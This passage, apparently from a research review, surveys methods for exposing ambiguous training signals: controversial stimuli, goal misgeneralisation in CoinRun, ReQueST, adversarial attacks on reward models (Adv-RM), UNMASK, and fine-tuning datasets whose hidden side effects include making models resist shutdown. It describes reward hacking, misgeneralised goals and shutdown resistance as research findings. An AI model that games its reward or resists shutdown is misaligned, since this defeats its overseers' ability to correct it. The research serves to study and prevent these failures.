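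These pairs separated the models further, and the three weakest did much worse than guessing. They also exposed errors in the strongest. When people chose between a real sentence and an altered one that a model rated at least as likely, they usually preferred the real one, so every model, including GPT-2, scored below 50%. Altered sentences can therefore have the same flaw as the noise images, but the natural pairs show that a large enough collection may already contain useful disagreements.

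### Keeping the images recognisable

*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to faces. The images came from two face generators, so each controversial image still showed a face. One generator, the Basel Face Model, has separate controls for features such as shape, pose and lighting. The other, StyleGAN3, produces more realistic faces but offers less control.

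The researchers compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. Some had learned to identify people, for example, and one had learned to recover the settings the Basel model used to draw each face. In each trial, a participant arranged six pairs of faces by how different the two faces in each pair looked, and the researchers compared this order with the one each network predicted. Half of the 864 participants saw randomly sampled faces, and the other half saw controversial ones.

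With random front-facing Basel faces, no two networks differed significantly. With controversial ones, four of the networks did significantly better than the other two. When the heads were turned, there were some differences even with random faces, but they were larger with controversial faces. On the researchers' correlation scale, the gap between two of the networks grew from 0.07 to 0.31.

No network was best on every set of faces, and none reached the noise ceiling. The network that recovered the drawing settings was among the best on Basel faces, while one trained to identify people in real photographs was best on the StyleGAN3 faces. The choice of generator therefore affects which hypothesis appears to be right. The Basel model is also designed to vary features independently, which a generator trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand might be unable to do.

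The controversiality score is a shortcut for a harder calculation. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte wrote that a program would ideally choose the image whose answer is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the models. This is called Bayesian optimal experimental design. The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* that connects this method to controversial stimuli.

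*ATLAS* (2026) uses an approximation of this calculation to design experiments on how people or animals make choices. It first generates a set of models that could explain the behaviour, then simulates each model's choices in a proposed experiment. An experiment scores highly if each model assigns a much higher probability to its own simulated choices than to the other models' choices. The search starts from a random design and changes it to raise the score. One trial appeared in the final design in all ten independent runs, which suggests that the search can find the same informative trial from different starting points.

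## Reward learning: goals that earn the same reward, and synthesised behaviour that separates them

Programs that learn to act face the same ambiguity as image classifiers. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to earn more. The reward serves the same purpose as a classifier's labels. If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, nothing in training favours the one the designers intended.

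### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels.

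The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. An agent that could no longer avoid the obstacles would instead have a capability failure.

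"Go to the end" is also ambiguous, since the agent could have learned to move right or to reach the wall. To test which it had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so its policy was to move right. However, its critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates, so the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

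In another test, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well, so whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on which of them the designers meant.

### How many exceptions are enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour on new levels, and higher percentages helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and tried a milder change. When the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a training level, the agent learned to find it anywhere in a new level, so moving the coin a short way from the end is enough to separate the two goals.

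The share of training levels that must separate the two goals varies between tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three simple grid worlds. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and an agent can learn to hoard keys because they are scarce in most training levels. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two goals in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1% in the dish task.

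Rare exceptions have little effect on average reward, just as held-out data barely distinguishes two classifiers that rarely disagree on it. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average, and at most a share ε of levels separate the two goals, some policy within that tolerance pursues the wrong goal. The theorem shows that average reward does not rule out such a policy, not that training will find it.

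Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what was possible. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected reward and the maximum covers all policies π′. An adversary, a second program, picks levels with high regret, and the agent trains to reduce it. The agent that runs to the corner has a regret close to 1 on levels where it misses the cheese, so the adversary keeps returning to them. In the ideal case, where the adversary is perfect and the agent gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent loses no more than ε on any mixture of levels.

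The researchers tested two adversaries. One only replays high-regret levels that have already come up, and the other also makes random edits to them. When 1% of the levels in the corner task were separating levels, both adversaries prevented the failure that still occurred with ordinary training. When given exact regret values, the editing adversary prevented the failure in all three tasks at every nonzero share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

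Computing exact regret requires a program that can already solve each level. In practice, one can estimate regret by subtracting the agent's latest average score from the best score it has ever had on that level. Suppose a level in the chest task has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one, its true regret is two chests but its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary discards the level. With this estimate, training with the editing adversary gave worse results on the chest task than ordinary training.

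Both adversaries failed when no training level separated the goals, unless their edits could create such a level, for example by moving the cheese. The method also assumes that the reward is correct on the unusual levels. This is true for cheese in a maze, because the game program can check whether the mouse has reached it. The assumption fails when the designers never specified what the reward should be on those levels, and a person then has to decide.

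### Two rewards and one answer

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used Aligned AI's ACE algorithm to recover both goals in *CoinRun*, then asked a person to choose between them. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, receiving no reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin. The person could choose by comparing two images, each typical of those that one function scored highly. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen function.

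| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule that only moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, with the reward a person chose | 71.70% |

Each figure comes from 50,000 new levels. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the ordinary agent's small lead over the fixed rule to its skill at staying alive. Using the single answer from a person gave a result about six percentage points higher than using the cautious average of the two rewards.

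The result is encouraging, but the paper doesn't describe how the company's proprietary algorithm found the two functions. It also gives no score for an agent trained with the true reward on the new levels, so readers can't tell how much of the remaining 28% was due to the wrong goal and how much to lava and monsters. And the agent had to visit levels in which the coin was already elsewhere. That is harmless in a game, but a self-driving car might have to leave the road to reach the informative situations.

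### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed to synthesise those situations instead. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), asks a person about behaviour that never took place. It works as follows:

1. Record some behaviour in the environment, without rewards, and use it to train a generative model. This model learns which starting states are likely and how each action changes the state.
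2. Train an ensemble of reward models, networks that predict how a person would rate what happens.
3. Search for a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, that scores highly on a chosen objective according to the two kinds of model.
4. Show the trajectory to a person, who marks its states as good, unsafe or neutral.
5. Retrain the reward models with the new labels and repeat.

Only when the reward models are good enough does an agent act on them in the real environment. For a trajectory τ, the search in step 3 maximises

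J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is the objective, p is the probability of the trajectory under the generative model, and λ sets how much realism matters. There are four objectives, each meant to expose a different error:

- Disagreement between the reward models finds behaviour whose value is still uncertain. This is the objective that separates candidate goals.
- High predicted reward finds behaviour that the models rate too highly. An agent trained on such a model would exploit the mistake, which is known as reward hacking.
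- Low predicted reward finds behaviour that the models consider bad. Some of it may be harmless, and the rest supplies examples of unsafe states that ordinary behaviour rarely reaches.
- Novelty finds behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled, whatever its predicted reward. It can reveal errors that all the models share and are confident about.

CoinRun makes the differences easy to see, though Reddy and colleagues did not use it. Suppose the ensemble has two reward models, one that gives 10 points for the coin and another that gives 10 for reaching the end.

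| Synthesised behaviour | Coin model | End model | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a coin at the end of the level | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Jumps over a coin halfway and reaches the end | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Falls into lava | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Searching for high reward finds the familiar behaviour in the top row, and searching for low reward finds the lava. Only the search for disagreement finds the skipped coin, and one label for it is enough to decide between the goals. If both models had learned to reward reaching the end, they would agree on every row, and the search for disagreement would find nothing. The search for high reward could then return either of the first two rows, and a person who saw the skipped coin would mark it as a failure. One reason to use several objectives is therefore that the ensemble may be poor.

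Reddy and colleagues compare such questions to the trolley problem. Few people ever have to divert a runaway trolley, but the question can separate two sets of values that agree about everyday situations.

### What synthesised behaviour gained

The experiments used simulated users, which were programs that had access to the true reward and labelled every query correctly. The tasks were classifying handwritten digits, steering a point across a plane to a goal while avoiding a trap, and playing the game Car Racing from images. One comparison method was to label ordinary behaviour instead of synthesised queries.

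Reddy and colleagues found that ReQueST learned reward models that transferred significantly better than those of earlier methods to environments with different starting states. It also taught the reward models to detect unsafe states without the agent entering those states during reward learning, and it corrected reward hacking before deployment. Synthesised queries had no advantage over ordinary behaviour when training and test conditions matched, which is expected because such a test cannot separate the goals.

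These results come from small environments, and a simulated user can't be confused by a blurry or impossible video. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the procedure with paid contractors. The agent saw an arena in first person and had to eat three apples, one of which was behind a gate that opened with a button. In one version, the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

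Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the generative model. Labelling took only 10 hours. For each short generated clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good the situation was at every moment. The first 500 clips used random actions, and the next 200 were clips that the reward model rated either very high or very low.

In the arena with the edge, training this way led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard agent, and most of the falls that did occur were the contractors' own. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. Rahtz and colleagues did not search for disagreement between reward models, so the experiment shows that people can label synthesised behaviour but does not show whether they can use it to choose between two goals.

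### When the deciding situation cannot appear

ReQueST can generate a query about a skipped coin only if its generative model can represent one. The term λ log p(τ) also penalises rare situations. Suppose the model puts the coin halfway along in one level out of 1,000, and at the end in the rest. Halfway levels then have a log-probability about 6.9 lower. If J is the difference in the table above, the skipped coin adds 10 to J, which outweighs the penalty of 6.9 at λ = 1 but not the penalty of 13.8 at λ = 2. If the recorded behaviour never included a coin anywhere but at the end, lowering λ does not solve the problem, because the search may produce images that make no sense. Image generators trained on completely correlated features have the same difficulty.

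A related situation may sometimes be enough. Rahtz and colleagues retrained their generative model without any recording in which a contractor fell, and the agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had been told to give low ratings whenever the agent was close to the edge, so an image of the fall itself was probably unnecessary. This helps when danger increases gradually, but it wouldn't help with the coin, because seeing an agent run towards a coin at the end of a level doesn't show what it would do if the coin were elsewhere.

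The ensemble must also include reward models that have learned each goal, but networks that differ only in their random starting weights often learn the same shortcut. ReQueST relies on chance to get both goals, whereas the CoinRun version of ACE searches for two different rewards from the start. A natural next experiment would combine the two approaches by training reward models to differ and using a generative model to synthesise behaviour on which they conflict.

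Labels can also introduce a new ambiguity. In the apple task, contractors followed instructions to rate each moment by how close the agent was to an apple. The reward model therefore learned an unintended goal, under which the best policy was to walk up to an apple and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues had to add a programmed bonus for eating the apple.

### Asking only when the vote is close

More recent work has kept the idea of an ensemble and made the questions more selective. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) plans new behaviour, cuts it into segments and pairs each with a segment from earlier behaviour. Every reward model in the ensemble then votes for the better of the two. If n⁺ of the N models prefer one segment and n⁻ prefer the other, the disagreement score is

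4 n⁺ n⁻ / N²

With ten models, a five-to-five split scores 1, an eight-to-two split scores 0.64 and a unanimous vote scores 0. The program shows a pair to a person only if the pair's score exceeds a set threshold. The person only has to say which segment is better, which is easier than rating a segment with a number.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use reward models to train systems such as chatbots. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. Its loss for one pair is

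−log σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the rejected one, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The language model then trains to produce responses with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many scoring rules fit the same comparisons, and a language model under pressure to raise its score will find responses on which the learned rule and people's real preferences come apart.

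Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, generate such responses deliberately. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second one scores poorly. When the target's score R₁ is above that of a typical response to the prompt, the writer earns

R₁ − λR₂

and otherwise it earns a lower amount. Here λ is a weight, usually greater than 1, on the second model's score. To see why it matters, take one response with scores of 4 and 1 and another with scores of 1.5 and −1.5. The difference is 3 in both cases, but both models like the first response and only disagree about how much. With λ = 2, the first earns 2 and the second earns 4.5, so the writer learns to produce the response that the second model considers bad.

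In a controlled test, a larger reward model was used as a proxy for human judgment. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeded if the target reward model scored the response above average and the larger model scored it nearly two standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while two older methods, which replaced words or changed the style of a text, succeeded on none. Against three leading reward models of the time, Adv-RM had a success rate of more than 80%. Those models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

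Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data, each as the rejected response in a pair with an ordinary one, and retrained the target reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Language models could train on the repaired reward models for three times as many steps before reward hacking began.

They also measured the correlation between their measure of disagreement and the larger model's quality score. It was −0.05 among ordinary responses, where disagreement predicted almost nothing, and −0.70 among the adversarial responses. This is a good reason to generate extreme cases instead of penalising every small disagreement, as some earlier methods did.

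Unlike ReQueST, Adv-RM adds disputed responses to the training data without having a person label them. It treats the second reward model's judgement as correct, which is safe when the dispute is over random text in the middle of an answer. But if the first model had learned to reward accuracy and the second politeness, Adv-RM would record a blunt, accurate answer as a bad response, even though the people who made the original comparisons might have preferred it. Having a person check a sample of the disputed responses would catch this with little effort.

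The method also cannot detect errors that the two models share. In the controlled test, the models had the same architecture and training data, and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the examples. If both had learned to reward long answers, padding would raise R₁ and R₂ together, and with λ above 1 this would lower the writer's reward. So when an attack no longer succeeds, it means that the second model no longer gives low scores to the answers the target scores highly, but the target may still reward answers that people don't want.

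## Text: finding shortcuts in the data and testing them with edited passages

A program can easily detect padding that could fool two reward models at once by counting words. It can also check whether a passage contains "never" or measure the length of its sentences. A researcher can therefore write a suspected shortcut as a line of code, run it on every training example and measure how closely it tracks the labels.

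Even if a feature closely matches the labels, a classifier trained on those examples may not use it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests separately whether a feature predicts the labels and whether the classifier uses it. It lists features that predict the labels, has a language model rewrite passages without them, and measures whether the classifier's answers change. Methods such as CFKD instead edit an image until the classifier's answer changes, then have a teacher judge the edit.

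### One correlation and two classifiers

Suppose that a training set has 500 favourable film reviews, all averaging more than 20 words per sentence, and 500 unfavourable ones with shorter sentences. Opinion and sentence length are completely correlated, so a classifier could score 1,000 out of 1,000 using either. To find out which one it uses, we can take a favourable review and shorten its sentences:

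- **Original:** "The first half drags, but the acting is superb and the ending, which I won't spoil, stayed with me for days."
- **Edited:** "The first half drags. The acting is superb. I won't spoil the ending. It stayed with me for days."

Two classifiers trained on this data might respond as follows:

| | Probability of "favourable", original | Probability of "favourable", edited |
|---|---|---|
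| Classifier A | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Classifier B | 0.97 | 0.15 |

The correlation in the data is the same for both, but only B seems to depend on it. The edited review is an ambiguous input, like the cow on sand, and it needs no new label because the opinion has not changed.

However, the edit also removed the words "but" and "and", so B would have given the same result if it had learned that favourable reviews contain "but".

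### How UNMASK lists the features

Ravuru and Srivastava's system finds candidate features in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads training passages in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch it proposes up to five superficial patterns, each with a line of Python that returns true or false for any passage.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each line of code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites those that don't. A program merges near-duplicates.
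3. The program runs the code on 5,000 passages. It looks for associations with the labels in 70% of them, then tests the strongest associations again on the other 30%.
4. It keeps the ten best patterns, scored by the strength of the association, how often the pattern occurs and how reliably it predicts the label.

The odds ratio measures strength. Suppose the review data had exceptions, so that 450 favourable and 50 unfavourable reviews had long sentences, and the numbers were reversed for short sentences. The odds of a favourable review would be 9 to 1 with long sentences and 1 to 9 with short ones, which gives an odds ratio of 81. Ravuru and Srivastava require a ratio of at least 1.5.

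Their main dataset was MultiNLI, which contains pairs of sentences where the first may imply the second, contradict it or do neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after checking and merging. The final ten included the negation shortcut that Lee and colleagues had used to test DivDis, although nobody had told the system to look for it.

### Which features the classifier uses

The first test uses real passages that have the feature but not the label associated with it. The program counts how often the classifier gives them that label anyway. In the version of the review data with exceptions, these passages are the 50 unfavourable reviews with long sentences. If B called 40 of them favourable, but only 20 of the 450 unfavourable reviews with short sentences, that would be a reason to suspect that B relies on sentence length. If the correlation is complete, there are no such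 reviews, so only edited passages can help.

For the second test, GPT-4o rewrites passages to remove the feature while keeping the correct label. The line of code checks that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new passage without seeing the intended label. If the feature remains or the labels differ, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava count a feature as used if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

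They applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that researchers often fine-tune as classifiers. BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six. The table shows five of them:

| Feature | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change in BERT's probability | Counted as used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Implied | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | By both |
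| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | By both |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 points | By both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 points | By BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | By neither |

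The feature with the highest odds ratio is the only one that neither classifier appeared to use. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as evidence that a model need not rely on a strong correlation in the data. But the average drop for BERT, 7.4 points, was almost as large as the drop for ordinary negation. The test had only 27 pairs, and they calculated that it had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so BERT may well use this feature.

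The fourth row is better evidence. Both classifiers were trained on the same data and tested on the same 78 edited pairs, but BERT's probability clearly fell while RoBERTa's barely changed (p = 0.91). Analyzing the training data alone could not have predicted that difference.

On film reviews, however, BERT used none of the features that could be tested. The system found ten features in each of two collections, IMDB and SST-2. Nearly all were words of praise or criticism, and their average odds ratio was about 5. Thirteen of the 20 appeared in enough passages to test, and removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one percentage point on average.

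BERT may still rely on praise, because GPT-4o had to keep each review's opinion intact. A review that lost "superb" still had to express approval in some other way, which BERT could detect. When the researchers instead erased the directions in BERT's internal representation that corresponded to these features, its accuracy on IMDB fell from 92% to 72%. So BERT uses something closely related to the listed words, though it doesn't need any particular one of them.

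### What an edit changes besides the feature

Ravuru and Srivastava checked the rewriting by hand. One reviewer read 100 accepted edits and found that 94 still had the correct label and 98 had lost the feature. The failures were subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which turns a direct contradiction into a weaker claim.

These checks show that an edit kept the label and removed the pattern, but the edit may also have changed something else or left the underlying feature in place. In one of the paper's examples, the second sentence claims that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o's version says the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The code's list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the program recorded the negation as removed. The instructions told GPT-4o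 not to swap in synonyms, but the code had no way to enforce this. If BERT responds to "cannot" much as it does to "no", the measured effect of negation is too small.

Other edits may make the effect look too large. Among pairs where the first sentence implies the second, 88.5% share more than two words. To reduce the overlap to two words, GPT-4o has to rephrase a large part of one of the sentences, and BERT's confidence could fall simply because the new wording is harder to follow. A useful control would rewrite the same pairs just as heavily but keep the shared words.

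A pair can also contain several features, and GPT-4o then removes as many as it can at once. It removed four from the temple example. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their figures are therefore upper limits on what each feature contributes.

They could test this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people labelled as toxic or not. When GPT-4o removed several features together, both classifiers appeared to use all ten features. When it removed one at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT. The largest effect, a drop of 66.8 points, came from insults such as "idiot". It's doubtful that insults are a shortcut, since an insult is often what makes a comment toxic, just as praise is what makes a review favourable.

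### Repairing the classifier

The lines of code can also sort training examples into groups, which replaces the work of labelling them by hand. Ravuru and Srivastava used the groups for Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits a network's last layer on balanced data. On CivilComments, they compared UNMASK's features with those from simpler methods. The score is accuracy on the worst combination of toxicity label and one of eight identities that comments mention, such as Christian or female:

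| Source of the features | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% ± 1.3 | 92.6% |
| The ten single words most associated with a label | 64.8% ± 6.9 | 90.4% |
| Single words that also pass UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% ± 0.9 | 90.5% |
| A language model's suggestions, untested | 65.1% ± 4.2 | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% ± 1.9 | 91.0% |

Earlier researchers reported 70.1% with hand-labelled groups, so the automatic groups seem about as good. The ten single words were all insults and covered none of the eight identities. UNMASK's features covered six of them, all except male and female.

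The advantage depends on the method of repair. Another method, product of experts, trains the classifier alongside a small model that is given only the shortcut features, so that the classifier learns what the small model can't predict. With this method, using single words as the shortcut features gave 69.3%, and using UNMASK's features gave 66.0%. The two repair methods ranked in the opposite order on MultiNLI. Reweighting the last layer did not help, while a version of product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test designed to catch classifiers that judge by shared words.

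The edited passages added little to the repair. Leaving out the one CivilComments feature that failed the stricter test raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first half of the system on RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models. Among the safety questions, answers that refused a request for personal information were far more likely to be preferred, with an odds ratio of 161. In another part of the dataset, answers of more than 300 words tended to be rejected, and in a third, answers that named a Harry Potter house tended to be preferred. They did not test any reward model on these features, so the results show only what a reward model could learn from such data.

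### Asking one model many times

In UNMASK, GPT-4o has to propose several different patterns for each batch. An alternative is to ask a language model the same question repeatedly, which assumes that an ambiguous question will get varied answers. Several tools for writing code do this by requesting multiple programs for one task and asking the user to clarify if the programs behave differently.

Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that this often fails. In one example, the task is to write a function that returns the largest value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. For the list 3, 7.5, "cat", 5, the largest number is 7.5 and the largest whole number is 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, but the task's tests require the largest whole number. This list distinguishes the two readings,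 but it can't expose the ambiguity if every program follows the same one.

To measure how common this is, they used three rewritten versions of MBPP, a collection of 378 short Python tasks. Earlier researchers had rewritten the tasks to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They asked three models released in 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B) for up to 25 programs per task. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same output on every test input supplied with the task.

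With ten programs per task, all ten behaved the same on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the version. With 25 programs, the range was 23.8% to 61.6%. On 23% to 55% of the tasks, the model used only one reading and it was wrong, compared with 10% to 16% for the original descriptions.

Repeated sampling fails because each answer comes from the same probability distribution. If a model produces the second reading with probability q, then n independent samples all miss it with probability

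(1 − q)^n

When q is 1%, ten samples miss the second reading 90% of the time and 25 samples miss it 78% of the time. Reducing the miss rate to 5% takes about 300 samples. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would raise the cost of the 378 tasks from about $13 to more than $391. The variety of the answers reflects the model's uncertainty, which can be very low even for a description that a person would find unclear. Networks trained from different random seeds have a similar problem when one feature is far easier to learn than the rest.

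Making the sampling more random helped only slightly. For GPT-4.1-mini on the original MBPP tasks, switching from nearly deterministic to much more random sampling lowered the share of tasks with a single wrong reading from 15.1% to 10.3%.

Richter and Papadakis also simulated the clarifying conversations by having a language model that knew the intended program play the user. On the ambiguous tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, far below the 75.8% it achieved with the original descriptions. On 23% of tasks it never asked a question, because its first ten programs all made the same mistake. When it did ask, it asked about a difference between programs it had already written, which could miss the real misunderstanding.

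The rewritten descriptions are also edited text, and their quality affects these numbers. Experts had validated them, but some may still have one reading that is much more natural than the others, and a model could reasonably choose that reading every time. However, the problem also occurs on the original tasks, which were not rewritten. Asking a model to list several readings before it writes code would probably work better than sampling, since that is a direct request for variety.

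### Reading the training data

Reading the training data can also show what a model will learn, as with film reviews that have conspicuously long sentences. But this method can fail badly, as Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) show in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They built 6,575 small datasets for fine-tuning language models, each with about 150 prompts and responses, and searched for ones that look ordinary but cause an unexpected behaviour. The examples in one dataset are everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the fine-tuned model responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

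Ye and colleagues tested whether people could predict the behaviour by showing 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers. The researchers chose from a list of eight behaviours, which included resisting shutdown and answering as if in the nineteenth century. They saw ten examples from each dataset and could open the rest. Ye and colleagues excluded four people who failed an attention check, which left 21 participants and 168 predictions.

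| | Named any behaviour the dataset causes | Named the behaviour it was designed to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The scoring in the first column is lenient because most of the datasets cause more than one of the eight behaviours, and 67% of them make a model resist shutdown. Always answering "resists shutdown" would have scored 67%, more than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave this answer when it did not name the intended behaviour, so its 57% in the second column is a better measure of its skill, and it is still well ahead of the researchers.

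The 64 datasets varied in how hard language models had found them to predict, but all came from a search for data with side effects, so we can't use the study to estimate how often ordinary training data has hidden effects. The study does show that careful reading can miss them. UNMASK would probably miss many too, because it can find only patterns that fit in a line of code and correlate with a label. The remaining option is to test the trained model.

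### Testing explanations by predicting the effect of an edit

Testing a language model on edited prompts also makes it possible to evaluate explanations of its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start from the idea that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Their system, CHIVE, works as follows:

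1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a stronger model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have the stronger model edit the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, collect 30 new responses and count how many still show the behaviour.
4. Have a separate judge score how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

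One program contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, the first value, and then adds the second. With the values 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the parameters were called a and b instead of max and min, it made the mistake in only one of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

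Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true.

The main question was whether tools for reading a network's internal state would improve these predictions. One tool answers questions about the state, another describes it in words, and the third breaks it into labelled components. The table gives the probability that a random true claim gets a higher estimate than a random false one, over 1,294 claims about Gemma:

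| Predictor | Conversation only | With question answering | With descriptions | With labelled components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among the claims where the feature did cause the behaviour, the written descriptions included that causal link for only 0.6%. A feature can be present, and even represented inside the network, without affecting the answer. UNMASK deals with this same gap in training data.

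These tools have done better at exposing habits that researchers trained into a model, perhaps because such habits leave traces unrelated to the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues also allowed only tools that read the model's internal state without changing it, because changing it would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to predict.

Their edits have the same problem as UNMASK's, since rewriting one detail of a long prompt can easily change another. They used two checks. In the first, a language model compared the original and edited prompts and flagged any edit that changed more than one thing. In the second, another program wrote its own version of the edit from only a description, such as "change the athlete to a musician", and reran the experiment. Each check removed about a tenth of the claims.

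The second check is more convincing, because an accidental change of wording is unlikely to recur in an independent rewrite. It would also improve UNMASK, where each result depends on GPT-4o's particular rewrites. But it can't separate features that change together under any wording. For example, every version of the film review with shorter sentences will have more full stops, and most will have fewer conjunctions.

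The checks also affect which behaviours remain in the test. Karvonen and colleagues discarded cases with a vague cause or an unstable result, such as a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after trivial edits. This makes the remaining claims more reliable, but the checks would probably also have excluded any behaviour that depends on several details of a prompt at once.
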